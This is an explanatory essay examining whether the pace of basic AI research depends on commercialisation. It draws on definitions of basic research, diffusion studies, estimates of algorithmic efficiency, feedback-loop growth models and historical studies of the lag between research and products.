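# Does the pace of basic AI research depend on the pace at which AI is commercialised?

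## The claim and its terms

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) produces methods, such as new ways to build or train a neural network, and companies turn some of them into products to sell. Economists and historians have long argued about whether commerce affects the pace of discovery, and AI forecasters now argue about it too. Some make the claim of independence, which holds that discoveries at the research frontier arrive at a rate of their own. If customers bought half as much AI, or twice as much, researchers would find the next important method at about the same time. Others reply that commerce affects research because sales fund it, mass-market hardware gives scientists cheap equipment, and users turn up problems and data that researchers would not have found on their own. Commerce may also harm research, for instance by drawing researchers away to work on products.

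People who think basic AI research advances independently of commercialisation can point to backpropagation, a procedure for calculating how much each adjustable number inside a neural network contributed to an error. Nearly all training of neural networks relies on it. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published its core in 1970, in a master's thesis on rounding errors, and firms began selling cheque readers and card-fraud detectors that depended on it about two decades later. Those who disagree can point to AlexNet, the image-recognition network from the University of Toronto that in 2012 convinced much of the field that large neural networks could beat hand-designed software. Alex Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics cards that Nvidia had made for video games, so spending on games had in effect funded the equipment. Both examples fit their side suspiciously well, and we can infer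 little from either about discovery in general.

### What counts as basic

The usual definition of basic research comes from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook that statistical offices follow when they measure research spending. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn what underlies phenomena and observable facts, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim. Experimental development draws on research and practical experience to make new products and processes or improve old ones. In the manual's computing examples, a study of general algorithms for handling large amounts of real-time data is basic research, and a study of how spammers operate, with a view to reducing spam, is applied research. A start-up that turns researchers' code into a marketing product is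 doing experimental development.

The aim of research determines whether it counts as basic or applied, but AI research is hard to classify this way. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, came from a group at Google in 2017 who tested it mainly on machine translation, a service Google already ran. Judged by its aim, that work looks like applied research. But the OECD also suggests asking how broad a range of fields the results could serve, and by that standard the transformer is about as basic as anything in AI, since researchers have since used it for text, images and protein structures. A middle category, "oriented basic research", covers work that people expect to yield a broad base of knowledge for solving known or future problems. Much of the research in company laboratories probably belongs there.

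Eurostat's *Glossary:Basic research* (2021) gives the same definition and adds that the results bring no direct or immediate commercial benefit. This is a fair description of most university science, but including it in the definition would bias the answer. Research that nobody can sell looks independent of sales by definition, even when commercial revenue pays for its computers and salaries.

For a question about pace, then, the result is a better guide than the motive. A *basic discovery* is a new method or finding of general use, such as backpropagation or the transformer, rather than a product built on it. It can come from a physics department or a translation team. It also differs from a rise in the *capability frontier*, the best performance any AI system has reached. A company can raise the frontier by spending more on computing power, without any new idea.

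### One method from paper to wide use

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, have gone through all the later stages within a few years. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported that large language models solve more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt includes worked examples with the steps written out. This was a basic discovery because it held across many kinds of task and anyone with access to a large model could apply it. Companies then trained models to produce such steps without the examples, and in September 2024 OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in ChatGPT.

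*Productionisation* is the engineering that turns a laboratory result into a reliable, affordable service. For example, a reasoning model writes far more text per answer than an ordinary one, so each answer costs more and takes longer, and somebody has to decide which users get it and for which questions. The OECD counts such work as research only as long as it produces new knowledge, and concedes that deciding where research ends takes "engineering judgement". Its example is a fighter aircraft that has passed its flight tests and gone into operational trials. The trials are not research, but if they expose a fault that engineers can only fix with new experimental work, that work is "feedback R&D" and counts as research.

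*Deployment* means putting a system into use, whether among outside users or inside the developer's own organisation. *Commercialisation* means selling the technology, from the first paid product to large-scale revenue. OpenAI did both at once with o1 by offering it to paying subscribers on the day of its release, but a company can also use a model in its own laboratory for months without selling it.

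*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms and households, together with the changes in working practice that this requires. Reasoning models spread slowly. In a September 2025 guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor wrote that under 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using these models daily almost a year after release. In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan gave fuller figures, which he credited to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: under 1 per cent of free users and under 7 per cent of paying users.

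Narayanan takes these numbers as proof that habits and skills are the bottleneck, but later events make that doubtful. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to use reasoning, and *AI as Normal Technology* itself reports that use of reasoning then rose dramatically. The rise came from a change in the product rather than from users learning a new skill, so at least part of what looked like slow diffusion was unfinished productionisation. OpenAI had already released o3, a stronger reasoning model, while most of its users ignored its reasoning models. For this one method, discovery does seem to have advanced regardless of demand, though OpenAI was earning money from ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions throughout.

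Large user numbers can overstate how far AI has diffused. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later had apparently reached only 200 million. They are also sceptical of surveys of doctors. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but that includes software that transcribes dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was about 12 per cent in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

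### Methods, applications and adoption

These complaints rest on a scheme that Narayanan and Kapoor adapted from the theory of how innovations spread. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, illustrates it with law. Building a new large language model is invention, using the model to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank audience, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and gives each stage its own measure and a factor that slows it.

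| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities (invention) | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding, when researchers crowd onto one approach |
| Products and applications (innovation) | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test whether a tool improves people's work | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
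| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each client or user | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Each stage needs its own measure because success at one stage is poor evidence of success at the next. Models can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan remarks that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. In the same slides he puts generative AI use at 40 per cent of American adults but only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The figures date from 2025 at the latest and will have changed since, but while diffusion is still under way one would expect a gap between the share of people who have tried a tool and the share of work done with it.

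The scheme has two drawbacks for judging whether research depends on commercialisation. Its first stage combines new methods with higher capabilities, so a benchmark score that rose because a company bought more chips counts as invention, just as a real discovery does. The scheme also does not treat money separately. Selling happens at every stage after the first, which makes it easy to forget that revenue from products may be paying for the new methods.

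Narayanan told O'Reilly that the pace of advances in capability follows a different logic from the pace of adoption, since adoption depends on how fast people and organisations can change. He means that fast research does not guarantee fast adoption. *AI as Normal Technology* accordingly predicts gradual effects on society even if capabilities keep rising quickly. Whether slow adoption would slow research is a separate question. Narayanan sees a loop from adoption back to innovation, so the scheme is not an argument that research is independent of adoption.

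### The linear model, push and pull

The idea that research sets the pace and commerce follows is much older than AI. From the 1950s to the mid-1960s, the standard model of industrial innovation was a sequence from basic science through design and engineering to manufacturing, marketing and sales. This is called the *linear model*, and its driving force is called *technology push*. A later rival, the *demand pull* model, starts with a market need, followed by development, manufacturing and sales. In this model, research mostly responds to what customers want.

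The classic case for putting science first is an argument for public funding. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the American government's wartime research, what the government could do for science in peacetime. Bush (1945) replied the following July, in *Science: The Endless Frontier*, that new products and processes rest on new principles, which come from basic research, which he called "scientific capital". He argued that the United States could no longer count on Europe to supply it, and that universities were the best place for the work because researchers there were under the least pressure for immediate results. But between 1930 and 1940 research spending by industry and government, most of it applied, rose from $140 million to $309 million, while spending by universities rose from $20 million to $31 million and spending by independent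 research institutes fell from $5.2 million to $4.5 million. Bush wanted a new federal agency with stable funds that would leave control of the research to the institutions that did it.

Bush wrote that the speed of scientific progress depends on how many trained scientists are exploring a frontier, and that the supply of such people is the real limit. Sales play no part in this account, so it seems to make the pace of basic research independent of commercialisation. But Bush was writing when companies paid for little basic research, which is why he asked the state to step in. Companies now finance much of the frontier work in AI, so the supply of trained people and the machines they use may depend on sales.

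The political scientist Donald Stokes thought that Bush's readers had separated basic from applied research more sharply than Bush did. According to Stokes's *Completing the Bush Model*, Bush identified basic research by its search for general laws, but readers treated his remark that scientists do it without thought of practical ends as a definition. The belief in a wide gulf between basic and applied science grew out of that remark. A companion aphorism was that basic research is the pacemaker of technological improvement. Stokes also finds in Bush a kind of Gresham's law (bad money drives out good), by which applied research drives out pure research wherever the two mix. Anyone who believes this cannot also believe that the pace of basic research is strictly independent of commerce, because more commerce would then mean less discovery.

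Critics have attacked the linear model for decades, chiefly because it leaves out feedback. Even the OECD, whose categories resemble the model's first steps, warns that the categories do not form a sequence and that experimental development can inform basic research.

Technology push does not imply that the pace of research is independent of commercialisation. Someone can believe that every AI product descends from an earlier laboratory discovery and that revenue from those products funds the next one. Demand pull does not imply dependence either, because customers who want chatbots may lead companies to make cheaper and more reliable ones without developing any new method. Showing that a product began in a laboratory, or that a company built it because customers asked, therefore leaves open whether more sales would have brought the next discovery sooner.

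### What turns on the answer

If AI companies earn half of what investors expect next year, forecasters will have to decide what that shows about the state of the technology. A follower of Narayanan would say it shows little, because organisations take a long time to adapt. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects this explanation in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calling talk of diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities". He argues that firms hire strangers all the time, and that taking on a copy of an already vetted model should be easier. If models could really do the work of human employees, he concludes, firms would be buying them.

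Patel infers from sales how good the models are today. Whether poor sales will delay future models is a separate question, and a forecaster can agree with Patel while still believing that the pace of research is independent of commercialisation. That forecaster would conclude from a bad year of sales that research had not yet got far enough, but would not take it as a reason to expect research to slow down. If research budgets depend on revenue, the same bad year would be a reason to forecast a later date for the next discovery, whatever one thinks of present capabilities.

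Governments face this question when they consider limits on the release of AI models. A rule that forbids a company to offer a model to the public stops sales, but the company can still use the model in its own laboratory. If discovery does not depend on commercialisation, such a rule would not slow it, so the rule would be useless to a government that wanted to slow frontier research. If discovery depends on revenue or on what developers learn from users, the rule would slow frontier research whether or not the government intended it.

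Policies that encourage the use of AI face the same uncertainty. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that policy has the most leverage at deployment, where benefits and risks become real, and gives less weight to the speed of development. Narayanan accordingly advises governments to promote diffusion rather than innovation. This advice assumes that governments can promote diffusion without speeding up innovation much. If the loop he describes from adoption to innovation is strong, subsidising hospitals or schools that adopt AI also indirectly subsidises frontier laboratories.

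## What independence would mean

The claim that AI research advances independently of commerce can mean several things, and evidence for one is often useless for another. The weakest version is that the pace of research and the pace of commercialisation are uncorrelated, so discoveries come no faster in years when sales grow quickly. Anyone with data on both can check this, but the result is a poor guide to what would happen if a government restricted sales. The two might rise together only because discoveries lead to products. They might also be uncorrelated in a given decade even though sales affect research, because new money takes years to produce new findings.

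A stronger claim is that sales have no causal effect on basic research, so a tax that halved sales and changed nothing else would not delay the next discovery. This would be true if commerce had no influence on research, or if its influences cancelled out, for instance because revenue paid for as many new researchers as product work took away. That balance would be fragile. If a government then paid researchers to stay in basic research, product work would no longer draw them away but revenue would still pay for new ones, so extra sales would speed up discovery.

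Some people who say that basic AI research is independent of commercialisation may only mean that sales don't affect the research within a few years. A laboratory that has raised its money, hired its staff and ordered its chips can carry on for a while after its customers leave. A forecaster could then ignore sales when predicting the AI of 2028, but not the AI of 2040.

Commercialisation could also change the direction of discovery without changing its rate. If customers pay for coding assistants, laboratories may find more ways to train models on code and fewer ways to control robots, with the same number of findings overall. In practice rate and direction are hard to separate, because measuring the overall rate requires deciding how much a coding method counts relative to a robotics method.

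All of these claims also depend on whether "sales" means actual or expected sales. A company that builds a laboratory this year bases that spending on revenue it hopes to earn later, so research may respond to sales forecasts and hardly at all to actual sales. Comparing each year's revenue with that year's discoveries could then show no relationship. But if investors lost confidence, research budgets would fall, perhaps while sales were still rising. Full causal independence means that changes in sales or in expected sales would not affect the pace of discovery. Independence from current sales alone is a much weaker and more plausible claim.

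### Cheaper chips as a common cause

Cheaper computing can speed up both research and commercialisation without either driving the other. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run gain in computing power per dollar at about 1.5 times a year, which halves the cost of a calculation roughly every 20 months. When chips get cheaper, a laboratory can run more experiments on the same budget and so discover more, while a company can charge its customers less and so sell more. Sales and discoveries would be strongly correlated, but a tax that halved sales would not change chip prices or the number of discoveries.

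This explanation suits earlier decades better than the present. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built a long series for the US stock of computing power and found that falling prices account for almost all of its growth. But *From AGI to ASI* reports that investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. On a logarithmic scale, spending has therefore contributed more than twice as much as cheaper chips to the recent growth in computing power, and how much companies spend depends on what they and their investors expect to earn. Chip prices also depend partly on commerce. If sales of AI products pay for the development of better chips, cheaper computing is part of a feedback channel.

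### Counting discoveries

Testing any of these claims requires a measure of discovery, and the usual measures give different growth rates. Counts of papers and patents go back furthest. Douglas and Verstyuk find that both double about every ten years, while measures built from machine-learning benchmarks double every two and a half to three years. A count of papers gives the transformer the same weight as a minor variation on it. Patent counts are worse for this purpose because companies file patents to protect products, so the measure is already tied to commerce.

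Computing power has doubled roughly every two years, five times as fast as the number of papers. To explain the gap, Douglas and Verstyuk use a standard economic formula in which research output is proportional to K^0.2 × L^0.8, where K is the stock of computing power and L is the number of people in relevant occupations. The exponent 0.2 means that a 1 per cent rise in computing power adds about 0.2 per cent to output, so doubling computing power with the same staff raises output by only about 15 per cent. Research would then depend on computing power, but not strongly. However, the 0.2 comes from the share of research organisations' income that does not go to pay, on the assumption that they divide their spending efficiently. It has not been tested by giving some laboratories more computers than others and comparing the results.

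The same paper remarks that the "AI winters", periods of reduced funding from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000, do not look like outliers in its framework. The formula already includes staff and computing power, so a good fit shows only that output matched inputs, not that research was unaffected by the lack of money. The data before 2000 also come at ten-year intervals, which could easily hide a six-year slump.

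Counting benchmark records has a different fault, in that it would make discovery look more dependent on money than it is. Computing power alone can raise the capability frontier, and revenue may well pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists computing power, algorithms and data as separate drivers of frontier progress, and reports that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

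*Algorithmic efficiency* is meant to measure AI progress without the part that comes from buying more compute. It is the inverse of the training compute (the computing power spent on training) that a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when a new method needs half as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b. They took about the same compute to train, but the later model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From models like these, Ho derives an efficiency improvement of two to five times a year.

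### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers have estimated this rate in several ways. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, used statistics on the performance and size of 231 models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with older and newer methods and extrapolated the differences to large ones. Ho reviewed the existing estimates and gave a personal best guess. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks how the minimum training compute needed to reach each capability score falls over time, and averages the results using subjective weights.

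| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | About 2.8 times (range 1.8 to 5.3) | The first and largest stage of training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | About 2.2 times | A set of known methods, extrapolated to very large models |
| Ho | About 10 times (range 2 to 50) | All training, including the later stages |
| MIRI | About 60 times | Reaching a level that some model has already reached |

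The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A developer can catch up by *distillation*, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation was a discovery at first, but each later use is closer to copying. MIRI's figure of 60 times a year is therefore a poor estimate of how fast researchers discover new methods.

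The measured rate may also depend on the benchmark and the level of performance, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out. Measuring how much capability rises each year for a fixed amount of training compute instead does not help much. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and their estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units per year on their scale.

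A deeper problem is that some methods help large models more than small ones. In figures Ho cites from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, when training took 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A company that trains the same transformer with more computing power therefore records a larger gain over the old design without any new discovery. Gundlach and colleagues attribute close to 90 per cent of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023, measured in logarithms, to methods whose benefit grows with scale. Most of that came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

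The researchers extrapolated these results to 10^23 calculations from experiments with at most 10^18, so the exact shares are uncertain. Ho also thinks better training data explain much of the measured progress. But if two discoveries account for most of the gain over six years, a smooth yearly rate mainly reflects how fast companies increased their computing power. None of the estimates is precise enough to show whether a good year for sales brought twice as many discoveries as a bad one.

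Commercial money may also have influenced which methods researchers found, apart from any effect on how quickly they found them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that laboratories may have developed methods suited to large models because they were increasing their computing power. With a fixed supply of computing power, they might have found better methods for small models, as academic groups already do to some extent.

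### Feedback loops as elasticities

That paper, published in September 2026 by a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of the evaluation organisation METR, also shows exactly where commerce could enter the process of discovery. Its subject is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The authors start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

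Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ ("A-dot") is how much it improves in a given period, and L is research labour. If the exponent λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the improvement, because some of them duplicate each other's work. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises.

The rest of the model uses elasticities. The elasticity ε(X, Z) is the percentage change in X caused by a 1 per cent rise in Z, with other things held fixed. In the Jones equation, ε(Ȧ, A) equals 1 − β. If this elasticity is 0.5, a 1 per cent higher level of efficiency raises the next improvement by half a per cent, so the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage improvement each year. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put this elasticity well below 1.

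The equation doesn't include sales, but it poses a difficulty for strict independence. If ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires a growing research effort, which someone has to fund. Discovery could still be independent of commerce if the money came from elsewhere, or if λ were zero, so that extra researchers made no difference. Extra researchers may make less difference than models of this kind imply. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that conventional models omit limits on how much research can happen at the same time.

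Cunningham and colleagues next add AI capabilities, C, which depend on algorithmic efficiency and on training compute, T. More capable systems help researchers improve the algorithms, which in turn makes the systems more capable. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop, and its strength is the product of the elasticities along it, ε(C, A) × ε(Ȧ, C).

Only a later version of the model includes commerce. It adds economic output, Y, which can stand for a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. Output generates data, D, and pays for training compute and two kinds of research compute: E for experiments, and K for running AI models as research assistants. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in inputs from outside the loops. This happens when the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1 (condition 4 in the paper).

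| Loop | Strength | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Core: better algorithms make better AI, which helps to improve algorithms | ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)) | 0.6 |
| Training and data: better AI raises output, which pays for training compute and generates data | ε(Y, C) × (ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)) | 0.3 |
| Research compute: better AI raises output, which pays for experiments and AI assistants | ε(C, A) × ε(Y, C) × (ε(Ȧ, E) + ε(Ȧ, K)) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)) | 0.3 |

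The values in the last column are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose ε(Y, C) is 0.3, so that a 1 per cent gain in capabilities raises output by 0.3 per cent. Let ε(Ȧ, A) be 0.5, ε(C, A) be 1 and ε(Ȧ, C) be 0.3. Let the elasticities for training compute and data sum to 1, and those for experiments and AI assistants sum to 0.5. The core loop is then 0.6 and each economic loop is 0.3. The total is 1.2, so progress accelerates. If ε(Y, C) is zero, both economic loops vanish, the total falls to 0.6, and progress slows unless someone supplies more researchers or computing power from outside.

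If research were causally independent of commercialisation, both economic terms would be zero, because output could not affect discovery. This could happen if ε(Y, C) were zero, though that would be odd, since it would mean that better AI brings in no extra money. It could also happen if AI earned a fortune that never reached the laboratories, or that bought them nothing useful. The model rules out the possibility that the money never reaches the laboratories by assuming that computing power and data accumulate in proportion to output. Because it assumes that sales pay for research inputs, it cannot show that research depends on sales, but it does show which elasticities one would have to measure to find out.

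If more capable models help researchers, the extra training compute from the training and data loop brings the next discovery closer as well as raising the capability frontier. Someone who believes that AI is speeding up AI research would therefore find it hard to defend independence by saying that revenue from AI only raises the frontier.

The threshold of 1 separates acceleration from slowdown, so it does not test whether research is independent of commercialisation. If ε(Y, C) in the example were 0.1, each economic loop would be 0.1 and the total would be 0.8. Progress would not sustain its own acceleration, but extra sales would still bring discoveries sooner. Conversely, a core loop of 1.1 would produce acceleration without any sales.

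### What the calibration leaves out

Cunningham and colleagues have put real numbers into only the core loop. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year, so a given percentage increase in effort brings the same percentage increase in efficiency. They estimate the response of capabilities to better algorithms at about 6.5, which means acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5).

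The observed figure is about 9 per cent per point. It comes from a survey in which Anthropic engineers said that the company's Claude models made them about four times as productive. The paper spreads that gain over a rise of 16 points since February 2025. It calls the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, but also takes the benefit per point to be growing.

The result is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold drops from 15 per cent to about 7, below the observed 9 per cent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a similar view with a different model. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 per cent of its simulations overall, but in none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of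 those with the fastest fifth.

Neither calculation directly addresses whether research depends on sales. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the economic loops for simplicity and because they expect the larger ones to be slower. Tadepalli holds the stock of computing power fixed for much the same reason. These choices fit the view that commerce has no effect on research within a few years, but both papers assume the delay rather than test it.

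Even good revenue figures would not fill the gap because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, most laboratory budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. They suggest reading Y as the budget available for research. ε(Y, C) then measures how much extra funding a gain in capabilities brings in from customers or investors. They list this among the quantities that still lack credible estimates.

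Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) make the economic loop part of their main result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their framework, on which Cunningham and colleagues build, is a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive (the technological loop). Higher output also finances more research in every sector (the economic loop). Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, where the model's growth becomes infinite, within six years. That date alone does not show how much of the speed-up comes from the economic loop.

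An earlier essay, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, gives judgement-based odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. Chip production has the best odds, but it also most obviously needs large investment, to pay for factories. More chips directly raise only the capability frontier, and they bring discoveries sooner only if researchers can use them to find new methods.

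## The argument for independence

People rarely set out the case for independence from start to finish, but its parts recur in arguments about AI, and together they make four premises:

1. Frontier research needs ideas, researchers and computing power, but no customers.
2. The lag between a discovery and its wide use is long and variable, so present adoption says little about present discovery.
3. Patrons, states and speculative investors can pay for research before there are any sales.
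4. Regulation and slow organisations hold back deployment but not the laboratory.

All four could be true without making research independent. They show at most that discovery can continue without sales, whereas independence means that doubling or halving sales would not change the pace of research. A laboratory that could survive without customers may still work faster with their money. Anyone arguing for independence must also claim that whatever customers contribute would have come from elsewhere or made no difference.

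### Research without customers

The London laboratory DeepMind built a program to play the board game Go when no customers were waiting to buy one, and in 2016 the program beat one of the world's best players. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who study the risks of advanced AI, discussed this progress in an online debate in September 2021. Christiano said Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980 (a stone is the usual unit of handicap). His best guess was that DeepMind's later version, which learned by playing against itself, arrived about ten years ahead of that trend.

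Christiano attributed the jump largely to earlier neglect, since hardly anyone had invested in better Go programs. Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI, agreed in a follow-up discussion, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, that DeepMind had increased spending on the problem enormously. DeepMind could afford this because Google had bought it in 2014 and could fund the work from advertising revenue, although Google had no customers for Go either.

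The first premise is true of customers for the particular thing under study, but less clearly so of customers in general, because researchers and computing power cost money and sales are one way to get it. A defender of independence can answer that extra money adds little to research because good ideas are the scarce input. In the formula Douglas and Verstyuk use, doubling the computing power with the same staff raises research output by only about 15 per cent.

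An elasticity of 0.2 is small, but investment in computing hardware has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the computing power available to researchers grew as fast, their output would rise by about 20 per cent a year (2.5^0.2 ≈ 1.2) and would be 2.5 times as high after five years. The elasticity is doubtful, and much of the hardware serves customers rather than researchers. Still, anyone who relies on a small elasticity to defend independence also has to show that the money at stake is small.

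### The long wait for wide use

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has long complained that people overestimate how fast technology spreads. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he separates four processes that he thinks forecasters confuse.

A new research idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes far longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. People then often rush to develop it, with major improvements every six months or so. Researchers published the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943 and had settled on the dominant variety by 1960. By one estimate, it then took about sixty years to get to today's language models, and for much of that time neural networks had no strong market.

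Hype is much quicker. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later almost all the AI advertisements he saw on them were about agents.

Even software, which costs nothing to copy, takes twenty years or more to deploy at scale, because some businesses wait to see how it works out for others and some people do not want to change how they work. Bell Labs began developing the Unix operating system in 1969, a free version called Linux followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. Hardware takes even longer. In 1987 Brooks attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway outside Munich. In 2026 he wrote that a car from Waymo, the American market leader, had dropped him in the wrong place the night before. Waymo then had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

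Brooks says that the last of the four processes, reshaping an economy, takes more than fifty years of continuous deployment. His examples include electricity in homes, commercial air travel and container shipping.

These are rules of thumb, and Brooks chose the examples. Economists have tried to measure the lags, and their estimates range from three to thirty years, mainly because they measure to different end points. Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, compared the accumulated output of academic science with productivity in American manufacturing. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, asked research executives at 76 large American firms when the academic findings behind their new products had appeared. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, on which Adams also worked, used citations between scientific papers.

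| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Academic research appears | An industry's productivity rises | About 20 years for science, 30 when it arrives through other industries, 10 for academic technology |
| Mansfield | The last academic finding that a product needed | First commercial sale | About 7 years |
| *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* | A university or company publishes a paper | Researchers elsewhere cite it | About 3 years |

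Mansfield would have found a longer lag if he had not excluded academic research done more than 15 years before a product went on sale. He noted that some people in the drug industry thought this period too short. Without the academic research from this period, 11 per cent of the firms' new products would have been delayed by at least a year. The share was 27 per cent for drugs and 1 per cent for oil. A follow-up with the same title, *Academic research and industrial innovation*, covered 1986 to 1994 and found that the lag had become significantly shorter.

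Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, measured the distance between research and patents in citations instead of years, using 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. A patent that cites a paper is one step away from it, a patent that cites that patent is two steps away, and so on. By this measure, 61 per cent of patents trace back to a research article, and 80 per cent of articles cited at least once lead forward to a patent. The usual distance is two to four steps. Most cited research is therefore connected to invention, but usually through several pieces of intermediate work, which may partly explain why the delays vary so much.

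All this supports the second premise as a warning about evidence. Low adoption of AI by firms today would be weak evidence that laboratories made no important discovery this year. Patel's argument from weak sales to weak models is open to this objection, at least for the newest methods.

Product sales could affect research quickly even if research takes a long time to lead to products. Suppose every discovery took twenty years to reach the market. A company would sell products in 2026 based on discoveries from 2006, but it would pay for its 2026 research out of its 2026 sales. If its customers left in January, it might have to dismiss researchers by the summer.

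None of the lag studies could have detected this effect. A patent cites the papers it builds on, but a physicist paid out of television sales does not cite those sales in a paper. Investment can arrive even sooner than sales revenue, because a demonstration may persuade investors to fund a laboratory years before it has anything to sell. Brooks himself describes this kind of funding when he complains that promoters use promises to manipulate capital markets. In his scheme, hype comes decades before wide deployment, so money can reach researchers long before most customers adopt the technology.

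### Two verdicts on basic science

In the 1960s two American studies traced finished technologies back to the research behind them and came to opposite conclusions about basic science. One, *Project Hindsight* (1969) by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covered 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile and a cargo aircraft. Teams of specialists compared each with its predecessor and looked for the new ideas that had made it better. They found 710 "events", each a novel idea and the work that tested it. They classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. Two events, or 0.3 per cent, were undirected science, which aims to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

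*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique in chemistry). About 70 per cent of the critical events behind them came from research with no application in view. The National Science Foundation, which paid for the study, funds much of America's basic research and so had an obvious interest in the result.

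Much of the disagreement came from how far back each study looked. The Hindsight teams counted only contributions made after the Second World War, a window of roughly twenty years, and ignored anything the earlier weapon had already used. Sherwin and Isenson reported in *Project Hindsight*, an article on the study's findings, that only 10 per cent of the innovations had existed when engineers designed the earlier weapon. That low figure is due in good part to a method designed to find what was new, so it doesn't prove that recent work matters most. By the project's own figures, basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took twenty years or more. The window therefore excluded much of the undirected science that had been around long enough to be useful. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s and found that undirected research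 peaked twenty to thirty years before the innovation.

Applying the twenty-year window to the TRACES results gives an estimate of its effect. Of every 100 events, about 70 were undirected research, and 70 per cent of those happened more than twenty years before the innovation, so the window would keep only 21. Even if it kept all 30 other events, undirected research would make up 21 of 51, or 41 per cent. The window alone could therefore cut the share from 70 per cent to around half, but not to 0.3 per cent.

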